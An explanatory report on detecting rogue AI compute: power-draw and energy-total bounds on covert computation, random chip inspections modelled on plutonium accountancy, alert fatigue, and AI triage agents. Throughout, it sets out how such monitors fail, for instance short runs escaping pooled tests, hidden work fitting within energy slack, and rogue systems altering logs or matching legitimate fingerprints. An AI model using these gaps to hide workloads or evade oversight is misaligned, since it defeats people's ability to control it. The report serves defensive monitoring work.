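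The extreme case is a permitted workload with the same regular cycle as training, such as some batch inference. It accumulates evidence just as a rogue workload would, so longer observation, which removes errors due to chance, makes a false alarm certain. If the workload scores above all 5,000 reference windows each time, the alarm sounds after ten minutes, and restarting the test produces the same alarm. If 1 facility in 100 ran such a workload, 10,000 facilities would give 100 false alarms from this source alone, ten times the number α was meant to allow.

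Kimpson and colleagues suggest comparing each facility with its own past windows, which would correct for an unusual but stable background. Collecting 5,000 five-minute windows takes about 17 days, and the monitor has to know that the facility had no hidden run during that time. If one was already under way, the test would treat it as normal.

Pooling also takes time, and a short workload may end too soon for it to work. A run under the harder disguise that ends within an hour will more likely than not escape detection, and no run shorter than ten minutes can set off the alarm. Large training runs usually last for weeks, so stopping early would be a serious setback for their operators. It may be much less of a problem for a rogue system that needs only a few minutes of computation at a time.

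The false-alarm rate also needs testing on real buildings, because the 3 false alarms in 2,000 days with no rogue workload came from simulated power readings. Even if the simulation is accurate, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 44 false alarms per 10,000 day-long tests. Nobody has yet run the test for longer than a day, although its main attraction is that false alarms are supposed to stay rare however long monitoring continues.

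## Checking totals and random samples instead of every workload

Each detector so far classifies a chip's activity, a job or five minutes of a building's power draw. An auditor can also avoid classification, either by adding up the energy that a group of chips used and checking whether the declared work accounts for it, or by picking some chips at random and closely examining what they have been doing. As legitimate compute grows, the energy check can rule out less and less, while random inspection still works but takes more resources.

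### How much hidden work an energy total can rule out

Every arithmetic operation on a chip uses electricity. If an operator declares how many operations its chips carried out last month, an auditor can calculate the most energy those operations could have used and compare it with the reading from a trusted meter. A reading above that maximum suggests that undeclared work was also running.

A reading below the maximum proves less, because the energy an operation uses depends on details that a power meter doesn't measure, such as the chip's clock speed. If the declared work used less energy than the auditor had to allow for, hidden work could use the difference without raising an alarm.

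Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate a covert-compute bound, the largest amount of undeclared computation that a given measurement cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of declared capacity, meaning the most operations of the declared type that the machine could have done in the same period. Only the total energy matters for this bound, whereas the same team's facility-power detector tests for the rhythm of training.

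If energy were the only limit, the bound would be:

bound = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + Δ*E* / (*r*_hidden × *C*)

| Term | Meaning | Where an auditor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Declared work as a share of the machine's capacity | The operator's declaration |
| *r*_high − *r*_low | Gap between the most and the least energy that a declared operation could use | Re-running some of the declared work |
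| *r*_hidden | Least energy that a hidden operation could use | Assumptions about what the hidden work is |
| Δ*E* | Uncertainty about energy used for anything else, such as idling and cooling | Measurements on site |
| *C* | Most operations of the declared type that the machine could do in the period | The chip's published specifications |

On an Nvidia A100, the team found that a declared operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one as little as 0.51. Each declared operation therefore leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for about two hidden ones. As a result, the researchers write, "more legitimate work offers more cover". If declared work takes up 20% of the chip's capacity, the first term of the formula is 0.43, and the uncertainty about overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 0.69. At 40%, the total is 1.11.

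Hidden work also needs time on the chip, so the final bound is the smaller of the energy limit and the limit set by spare time. This bound peaks at 1.16, when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. It can exceed 1 because chips do some types of operation faster than the declared type. The bound falls on busier chips, and a fully occupied chip has no room for hidden work. But growth in the world's AI compute mostly adds new chips, each with its own spare time.

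The figure of 1.16 assumes that every unknown takes its worst value at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested real runs on an A100, comparing honest runs with runs that contained hidden work but used about the same energy. Hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the check. This puts the true limit for this kind of audit between 0.41 and 1.16, so an energy total is weak evidence by itself.

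The formula also assumes that the declared work ran. If a rogue system took over chips assigned to a declared job, the energy total could look normal, and the only clue might be that the job's results never arrived.

### What a larger fleet does to the bound

An auditor who knows more than the meter reading can rule out much more. The next table shows how far the bound falls as the auditor learns more. Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The paper doesn't extend the bound to a whole facility, so multiplying its single-chip figures by the number of chips in a fleet is only an illustration.

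| What the auditor knows or assumes | Bound | Room for hidden work among 100,000 chips | Among a million chips | Fleet size at which a 10,000-chip workload could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the type of declared operation | 1.16 | All of it | All of it | Any |
| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 34,000 | 340,000 | 29,000 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model computations tested | 0.071 | 7,100 | 71,000 | 141,000 |
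| The chip was working throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 | 5,900 | 59,000 | 169,000 |
| Overhead, measured directly | 0.030 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 333,000 |

Under the strictest conditions in the main analysis, the result was 0.059, which leaves room for 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A rogue workload using 10,000 chips would push that fleet's total over the maximum. A fleet of a million chips has room for 59,000 chips' worth, so the same workload could go unnoticed with the same meter. The critical size, above which this workload could be hidden, is about 169,000 chips. If the A100 results carried over, OpenAI's compute would have passed that size during 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates.

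Better information can offset growth only temporarily. Lowering the bound from 0.34 to 0.059 is a nearly sixfold improvement, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would cancel it in less than two years.

An outside auditor can't meet the strict conditions today. Re-running the declared work helps only if the auditor knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, and Kimpson and colleagues write that nobody yet has a deployable way to establish that speed from outside. Without that information, the bound stays at about 1. They also assume that the auditor's chips behave almost exactly like the operator's. Readings from several A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but they estimate that the 0.34 in the table would be about 0.54 with hardware from a different manufacturer.

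A company searching its own chips for a rogue AI system is in a better position because it can re-run its own jobs and read clock speeds from the chips' counters, provided the rogue system can't alter them. The assumption about hidden work also fits a rogue language model, though the researchers tested only two configurations, both built from one layer of Pythia, a small model. The company would still need an accurate count of the operations in every permitted job, which is a lot of record-keeping for a fleet that serves millions of users.

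### Errors that average out and errors that add up

The uncertainty grows as fast as the fleet if the errors are systematic. More data makes an average more precise only to the extent that the errors are random and cancel out.

Suppose an auditor's estimate of each chip's energy use is typically off by 5%. If the errors are random and independent, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of chips. For 100,000 chips, that error is typically about 16 chips' worth of energy, and for a million it is about 50. A 10,000-chip workload would stand out clearly in either fleet.

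If the auditor's reference chip uses 5% less energy than the operator's chips, every estimate is too low. This systematic error grows in proportion to the fleet, from 5,000 chips' worth to 50,000. Measuring for longer doesn't help, because next month's estimates will be too low as well.

The covert-compute bound behaves like a systematic error because a dishonest operator could run every chip in whatever way leaves the most room for covert compute. Kimpson and colleagues leave out random meter noise because it matters so little over a long period. A rogue AI system usually has less control over the permitted jobs around it, so part of the uncertainty about their energy use might average out. Finding out how much would require measurements on a real fleet.

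### The same problem with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades ago. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Inspectors use a method called nuclear material accountancy, in which they measure how much plutonium enters, leaves and remains inside the plant, and look for a shortfall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out these inspections, advises in its safeguards glossary that random and systematic errors be estimated separately when calibrating an instrument.

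The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first nuclear weapon would need. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large plant planned at Rokkasho in northern Japan. Eight kilograms would be only about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through the plant each year, while the measurement error was about 1%. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect is:

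detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645. Inspectors set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero so that an honest plant has a 5% chance of setting it off. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold to have a 95% chance of being caught. Miller calculated that, with one inventory a year, a loss at Rokkasho would have to reach 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities, to have that chance of being caught.

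The same method would nearly have worked at a small plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes one at Karlsruhe in Germany that produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable loss there would have been about 10 kilograms, not much more than the IAEA's target. The method became inadequate as throughput grew, just as a 10,000-chip workload can become undetectable as a fleet grows.

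Inspectors can detect smaller losses by taking stock more often. In a week, about 144 kilograms would pass through Rokkasho, so the detectable loss would be under 5 kilograms. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories are impractical. Even with them, a thief could take 150 grams a week and have about 8 kilograms after a year. Adding up the weekly results would help only if their errors were independent, and even then the error over the year would be about 10 kilograms.

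Taking totals more often helps even less against a rogue workload, because a weapon needs a fixed amount of plutonium while a rogue AI system needs a steady supply of computation. Under an hourly bound of 5.9%, the system could still use 5.9% of the fleet every hour. Over a year, that share of 100,000 A100s at full speed would come to about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the EU AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk" if all of them went into training.

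According to Ehinger and Johnson, everyone involved recognised from the start that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at a plant of Rokkasho's size. The inspectors therefore added other checks:

- estimates of the plutonium inside the plant while it was running, with verification about every ten days
- continuous monitoring of the liquids in the plant's tanks
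- a laboratory on site, so that results came back quickly
- random sampling and visits at short notice
- more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras

These measures were expensive, and inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing the camera footage. Ehinger and Johnson judged that a well-trained inspector inside the plant was still the most valuable resource. How well the whole system works at full scale remains unknown, because the plant has been delayed repeatedly and was still unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

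### When a total is wrong for an innocent reason

A false positive in nuclear accountancy is usually a real discrepancy with an innocent cause. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan where the accounts were short by 69 kilograms of plutonium in 1994 because powder had built up inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had brought the shortfall below 10 kilograms. At the Thorp plant in Britain, the first sign of a leak came from the accounts in 2005, about eight months after it began. The leaked liquid contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, which was missing from the process but had not been stolen.

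In the energy check, a false positive is an honest facility whose total energy use exceeds the calculated maximum. This never happens if the maximum is right, but the auditor has to calculate it from a limited set of measurements. A faulty cooling system or a permitted program that uses unusually large amounts of power could push the total above the maximum. The auditor would then know roughly how much energy was unexplained, but not which of the facility's thousands of jobs had used it.

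Checking totals has the advantage that the number of alarms depends on how many facilities there are and how often the auditor draws up a total, not on the number of chips or jobs. At the 5% false-alarm rate used for plutonium, an honest plant would have a false alarm about once in 20 years with yearly inventories, but two or three times a year with weekly ones.

### Inspecting chips at random

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes random inspections to enforce rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The system works as follows:

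1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner must supply a matching training record. A computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of it to confirm that it is genuine.

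A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If the run used a share *q* of all chips, about 3/*q* random inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For a workload that occupies 1 chip in 10,000, inspectors would need to check about 30,000 chips. If the fleet grows tenfold and the workload stays the same size, they would need to check about 300,000.

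Inspectors must examine the same fraction of the fleet however large it is. For a 10,000-chip workload, that fraction is 3 in 10,000.

| Fleet size | Room for hidden work at a bound of 0.059 | Inspections to find a 10,000-chip workload with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,900 chips | 30 |
| 1 million | 59,000 chips | 300 |
| 10 million | 590,000 chips | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 5.9 million chips | 30,000 |

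In the second row, the energy check can no longer rule out the workload, but 300 inspections would probably find it. This is a strong argument for random inspection, if each inspection is reliable.

Shavit's estimates allow for chips that took part in a run but did not record a fingerprint. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a month-long run would have at least one. To catch a run of about 10^25 operations with 90% probability, inspectors would have to carry out 771 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s and 77,200 for an owner of 10 million.

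He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world, assuming 10 million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The world's AI compute was about two-thirds of that total at the end of 2025 and has probably passed it since.

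If total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, the same search would need about 3,600 inspectors after three years. This holds whether the growth comes from more chips or faster ones, because the same run needs fewer chips when they are faster. More efficient training methods would raise the number of inspectors further. The number would stay flat only if inspectors checked only runs near the frontier, which grow in size along with the fleet.

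A few thousand inspectors would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI chips and data centres. The harder problems are technical and political. Kimpson and colleagues note that monitoring software an outsider could trust in this way doesn't exist yet. Owners would also have to let inspectors into their data centres or send chips away for examination, and inspectors would need a complete list of chips to sample from.

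### What inspections would miss, and what they would flag by mistake

Random inspection also brings back part of the classification problem. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model and so should be recording fingerprints. Until there is one, he expects some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would not cover a rogue workload on those chips.

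A short workload is harder to catch than a long one. If chips record a fingerprint every ten days on average, only about 10% of the chips used for a one-day workload would have a fingerprint from it, so inspectors would need about ten times as many inspections. But a recorded fingerprint stays available after the workload ends, which is an advantage over a meter that nobody was watching.

The more serious gap for rogue AI is that the fingerprints identify a model, not the person who approved its use. Shavit suggests that the method could extend to inference, but the fingerprint of a rogue copy of a permitted model would match a legitimate training record. As with power readings, inspectors would also need to know who started the job, which requires some registration of workloads.

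A false positive in this system is a chip that fails inspection even though its owner followed the rules. The owner may have lost the training record, the re-run may not reproduce the original weights closely enough, or somebody may have damaged a tamper-proof seal during a repair. In Shavit's design, a failed match leads to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt. An honest owner can often resolve it by producing a better record, which isn't possible when the only evidence is a suspicious power reading.

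Sampling reduces the number of chips inspectors have to check, but not the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Suppose 1 honest chip in 1,000 fails inspection for an innocent reason. If 1 chip in 10,000 is rogue, 30,000 inspections would find about 3 rogue chips on average and 30 honest chips that fail. If the number of honest chips then grew tenfold, inspectors would need 300,000 inspections to find 3 rogue chips on average, and about 300 honest chips would fail.

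## Alert fatigue and the limits of investigation

A failed inspection or an alarm is useful only if somebody follows it up, and investigators have limited time. Alert fatigue is the decline in their attention and care when they face many alarms that are mostly false. When there are too many alarms, investigators may miss a real case because they never open the alarm, dismiss it too quickly, or have already raised the detector's threshold to keep the queue manageable.

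The evidence on all three comes from ordinary computer security. Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers for attacks and investigates alarms. The most common team size is 2 to 10 people, according to the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025).

### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. The title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent gave a matching figure of 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another found 50 legitimate alerts in 200.

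Most of the false positives that people described to the researchers were "benign triggers", where the detection rule matches exactly what its author intended but the activity is legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm.

A permitted training run that sets off a training detector is a benign trigger too, and an investigator can clear it only by finding out who approved it.

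Centres also differ in what they count as a true positive. At the centre studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), an alert counted only if it led to an incident report. A report normally required at least one step of an attack to have succeeded, so an alert that correctly detected a failed attack usually didn't count.

The best measurement comes from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, which is closer to an AI cluster than most offices are. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

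| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114 in the top row. Counted by incident, real attacks were far rarer than the 0.01% figure would imply.

### Alarms that nobody opens

The Illinois centre dealt with 45% of its alerts by automatically blocking some attackers, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

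Other centres have far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, although it also cites reports of more than 10,000. Estimates of how many alerts go unopened also vary. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the share at nearly half in many organisations. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives 63%, from a survey of 1,450. Security companies ran both surveys and a vendor sponsored Fuchs's paper, so these figures are good evidence that the problem is common but poor evidence of its exact size.

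A simple model shows what unopened alarms do to a detector:

effective sensitivity = detector sensitivity × share of alarms investigated × chance that an investigator recognises a true case

Suppose 20 analysts each clear 30 alarms a day, at 16 minutes per alarm, for a total of 600. The power-meter tracker, which checks 10,000 facilities every five minutes, would send them 28,800 false alarms a day. They could open about 2% of the alarms, so if they chose at random, they would open about 2% of the true ones too. Opening every alarm would take 960 analysts.

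The next table assumes that the detector catches 96% of true cases and that analysts recognise 79% of the true cases they open. The 79% figure comes from a small field study described below.

| Change | Share of alarms investigated | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| The detector catches every true case | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Analysts recognise every true case | 2.1% | 2.0% |
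| Twice as many analysts | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Only 600 false alarms a day | 100% | 76% |

Better detection and better analysts barely help while 98% of alarms go unopened.

The 2% figure applies to a rogue workload that sets off one alarm. A training run that lasts all day sets off about 78, even under the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested. Analysts who choose alarms at random have about an 81% chance of opening at least one of those. They would do even better by sorting the queue by facility, because a facility with no rogue workload has only about three alarms a day. A rogue workload that runs for five minutes gives them only one chance to catch it.

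Sorting by severity can also work well. In data on 25 million alerts, Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. The other 99% or so began with alerts labelled more severe, so a team that can't open every alert should start with those. Intezer, which sells automated triage, presents the 1% as a dangerous gap. Rogue workloads have no comparable track record, so severity labels for them would be much less reliable at first.

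### Alarms that people dismiss too quickly

In 2013, attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection system had spotted the malware. Target's security team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Many security centres do the same because they have seen so many false alarms that they don't trust a tool to act by itself.

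In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six past cases from their own security operations centre, with the usual tools and about five minutes per case. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right. Two of the cases were real security problems. Nine analysts recognised one and ten recognised the other, for a combined detection rate of 79% (19 of 24).

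The analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. Several said information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's equipment database. One analyst finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and was very confident, but was among the three weakest performers.

This suggests that analysts often rely on whether something feels normal. Intuition may work well for attacks they have seen many times, but few analysts have seen a rogue AI workload, and they will usually be able to find a familiar explanation for one. ROME's developers also misread the first alerts.

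It is less clear how much of this is due to fatigue. None of these studies measured whether the same analysts became less accurate when given more alarms, and time pressure, poor tools and inexperience could produce the same mistakes. In an earlier interview study that Alahmadi and colleagues cite, security staff didn't consider false positives a serious problem.

Staffing hours also matter. In the November 2021 break-in at Illinois, the first alert came within two minutes of the intrusion, at 3:44 in the morning, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until 7:11. Most attacks on the centre began outside working hours, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

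### Alarms that people switch off

Analysts can also shorten the queue by changing the detector. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a particular program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

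Exclusions usually made sense when someone added them. But adding one takes a minute, while removing it requires knowing why it was added and whether anything now depends on it. Exclusions were just as likely to persist when the rule was the collection's only defence against a particular kind of attack. A program with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location.

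A monitor that ignores a building's known training-like power rhythms is adding exclusions of the same kind, with the same risk.

Still, an overloaded team is often right to raise its threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches only half of true cases but produces 600 alarms a day instead of 28,800. Analysts can then open every alarm, and effective sensitivity rises from 1.6% to about 40%. The team should choose the threshold to match its capacity, write down what it expects to miss, and lower the threshold again when it has more time.

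### When an improbable alarm is worth acting on

Most alarms are false, but that is no reason to ignore them all. Acting on one is worthwhile when:

probability that the alarm is true × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a single alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has about a 0.3% chance of being correct. If stopping a rogue workload avoided a hypothetical loss of $1 million, the expected benefit of acting on the alarm would be about $3,000.

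| Action | Cost | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Check the job's log | $20 | 0.002% |
| Ask the customer about it | $200 | 0.02% |
| Suspend the customer | $50,000 | 5% |

The alarm justifies the log check and the question but not the suspension. A log check prevents harm only through the suspensions it leads to. If the analyst recognises 79% of true cases and then suspends the customer, the expected benefit is 0.3% × 79% × $950,000, or about $2,250. That is still more than 100 times the cost of the check.

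Only the loss that acting would prevent counts. Stopping one job may prevent very little if copies of the rogue system are also running elsewhere.

When a miss could be catastrophic, the rule justifies acting on much weaker evidence. With $10 billion at stake, suspending a workload would be worthwhile even if the probability that it was rogue were only 0.0005%. A workload flagged by the classifier would be more likely than that to be rogue, even if only 1 workload in a million were rogue.

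The monitor should not suspend every facility it flags. At a 1% false-positive rate every five minutes, it would suspend 94% of innocent facilities within a day. Customers would then have nowhere else to go, so the $50,000 cost per suspension would no longer hold, and the operator would soon switch the detector off.

Higher stakes also don't give analysts more time to investigate. If every alarm in the queue becomes a thousand times more important, 20 analysts can still open only 600, and the higher stakes don't help them choose which. When a team is at full capacity, checking the logs for one alarm means leaving another unopened. High stakes are a good reason to hire more analysts, rank alarms better or buy a more accurate detector, but all of these take time.

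Automatic action can save time if mistakes aren't serious. The blocking system at Illinois acted without waiting for an analyst, and about two-fifths of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. The centre could accept that error rate because temporarily blocking an outside address does little harm. For a suspected rogue workload, a comparable step might be to cut its internet access for a few minutes while someone checks who started it.

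### Waiting for repeated signals

A monitor can respond to an alarm by waiting to see whether more follow, rather than ignoring it or suspending the customer immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this choice for systems with very few hackers among their users. Acting on every signal wastes effort because most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper derives the best length of time to wait before responding to a signal. That policy is often hard to apply, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, this version did better than two common approaches, one based on Bayes' rule and one that acts after a fixed number of signals.

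The suspension threshold in the table is 5%. One alarm from the telemetry classifier gives a 0.3% probability that a workload is rogue, so the monitor waits. A second, independent alarm raises the odds by another factor of 32 and brings the probability to 9%, which is enough to act.

A permitted program that always resembles training would set off both alarms, so a second signal from a different source, such as unexplained network traffic, would be much stronger evidence.

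In the month before the Illinois break-in, the attacker's address scanned the centre's machines on five separate days and set off an alert each time. None of the scans was remarkable on its own, but about 75% of the attacking addresses that the centre blocked were active on only one day. A rule that counted active days could therefore have drawn attention to this address before the break-in.

Waiting also gives a real intruder more time. If a rogue workload does $10,000 of damage an hour, waiting an hour on a 0.3% suspicion costs about $30 on average, far less than a needless suspension. But if the workload could copy itself elsewhere within minutes, waiting could lose most of the benefit of catching it. The monitor should therefore start inexpensive checks at the first alarm but wait before doing anything drastic.

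### Letting AI investigate the alarms

AI agents can search logs and decide whether to close an alarm or pass it to a person, and this is no longer unusual. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of the 444 security professionals surveyed used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley's main worry is that analysts will trust output they can't check.

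Measured results vary widely. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from attacks. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, and with each one the agents wrongly dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models might do considerably better.

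The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. Asking agents to review their own decisions made them less accurate. One method corrected 16 mistakes this way but changed 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA on the same model. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has either found positive evidence that the activity was harmless or completed a sufficiently thorough search. It wrongly dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and cost about 11 cents per alert.

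*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cases. The agent dismissed 14 of 475 real incidents (2.9%) and rejected 73% of the false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts miss 10–15% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but this estimate comes from operational records, not from the same test.

The next table applies these error rates to the 28,800 daily false alarms, with 600 places in the analysts' queue.

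| AI triage | True cases wrongly dismissed | False alarms left for analysts | Flagged true cases that an analyst opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28,800 | 2% |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% | 7,700 | 8% |
| Best of the five common methods | 40% | about 30 | 60% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 340 | 97% |

Even the method that dismisses 40% of real attacks does far better than a team that opens 2% of its alarms. For an overloaded team, the number of false alarms a triage system removes can matter more than the few extra cases it misses. Running AIDA on the whole queue would cost about $3,100 a day.

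AIDA's row is probably too optimistic for workload alarms. More than 40% of the harmless alerts in its test were routine successful logins to a mail server, which are fairly easy to dismiss. Amazon's engineers designed their false alarms to look suspicious, so their test is a better guide to permitted work that closely resembles a rogue workload.

The table also assumes that the triage system's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If an AI agent reads the same power trace as the detector, the same programs will tend to fool it. It needs other evidence, such as who submitted the job, what they asked for and whether anyone approved it. Even then, some cases may be impossible to tell apart. In three of AIDA's seven misses, the alert's log entries differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. Tsegai and colleagues also warn that an adversary could influence the evidence,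 which a rogue system with access to the logs might well do.

False dismissals are hard to notice because nobody normally looks at a closed alarm again. Suppose an AI system closes 28,000 alarms a day, one of which is real. An analyst who rechecks 50 closed alarms a day would find a real one about once every year and a half. A faster way to measure the error rate is to run harmless workloads that imitate rogue ones, without identifying them as tests to the triage system, and count how many of their alarms it closes. By the rule of three, about 100 independent tests without a wrongly closed alarm would show that the system probably misses no more than 3% of such cases.

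## Whether anomaly detection still helps when AI work is everywhere

Triage can only help with workloads that have set off an alarm, and there is a simple argument that anomaly detection will soon stop raising alarms for rogue AI:

1. An anomaly detector can find a rogue workload only if the workload looks unusual.
2. A rogue AI system mostly looks like AI: it runs a large model, writes code and calls other programs.
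3. AI is becoming the normal load on computers of every kind.
4. A rogue AI system will therefore look normal.

The likelihood ratio for the signal "this is AI" is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. If every rogue workload is an AI workload, the sensitivity is 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted work that is also AI.

| Share of permitted work that is AI | Likelihood ratio of "this is AI" |
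|---|---|
| 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 1.05 |

The first row might describe an office's file servers, while the last row is closer to an AI data centre, where an investigator learns almost nothing from finding that a chip is running a language model.

More detailed signals are weakening too. A program that wrote code at three in the morning, ran it and then started a dozen other programs would once have stood out on a company network, but a permitted coding agent may now do that every night. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 software developers' computers, 43% of which had two or more AI coding tools.

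An anomaly detector that flags a fixed share of jobs will keep flagging them even when rogue jobs no longer look unusual. Suppose it scores 10 million jobs by how unusual they are and flags the top 0.1%. It will flag 10,000 jobs whether or not any are rogue. If rogue jobs look like legitimate ones, each has the same 0.1% chance of being flagged, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1. With 10 rogue jobs in the fleet, investigators who checked all 10,000 alarms would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one.

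### Unusual work is usually harmless

Even if rogue workloads did look unusual, most unusual workloads would still be innocent. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this point about network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which tried to explain why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors and network operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble known examples than at finding important things it has never encountered. An anomaly detector can flag unusual traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Normal traffic also varies so much that harmless anomalies appear all the time.

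Fifteen years later, Gelman and Bergeron of the security company Sophos ran into the same problem while searching for malicious commands among about 50 million different command lines a day (*Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*). They ran three anomaly-detection methods on a month of this data, removed near-duplicates and used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to label each remaining anomaly as harmless or malicious. The anomalies were most useful as a very diverse collection of harmless commands, which the researchers added to the training examples for an ordinary classifier.

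They measured the improvement by the chance that the classifier gives a random malicious command a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a difficult set of commands labelled by experts, their more developed classifier went from 0.61 to 0.89. A simpler classifier improved only from 0.71 to 0.77, and a scaled-down version of the method, which sampled 4 million commands a day, hardly helped the simpler classifier. The more developed classifier had scored 0.998 on an easier test before the improvement, so that test did not reveal the problem.

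When the language model called a command harmless, it was right nearly 100% of the time. This figure also depends on the base rate. If only 1 anomaly in 1,000 is malicious, a program that labels everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time. The improvement in the classifier is better evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier raises at the strict threshold that a rare target requires.

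People who monitor AI chips could copy this approach. Unfamiliar kinds of legitimate work can cause most of a detector's false alarms, and an anomaly detector is a good way to find such work early. Someone can then confirm that it is harmless and add it to the classifier's training examples. This works even if rogue jobs look ordinary. The main risk is that someone labels a rogue job as harmless, which would teach the classifier to ignore others like it.

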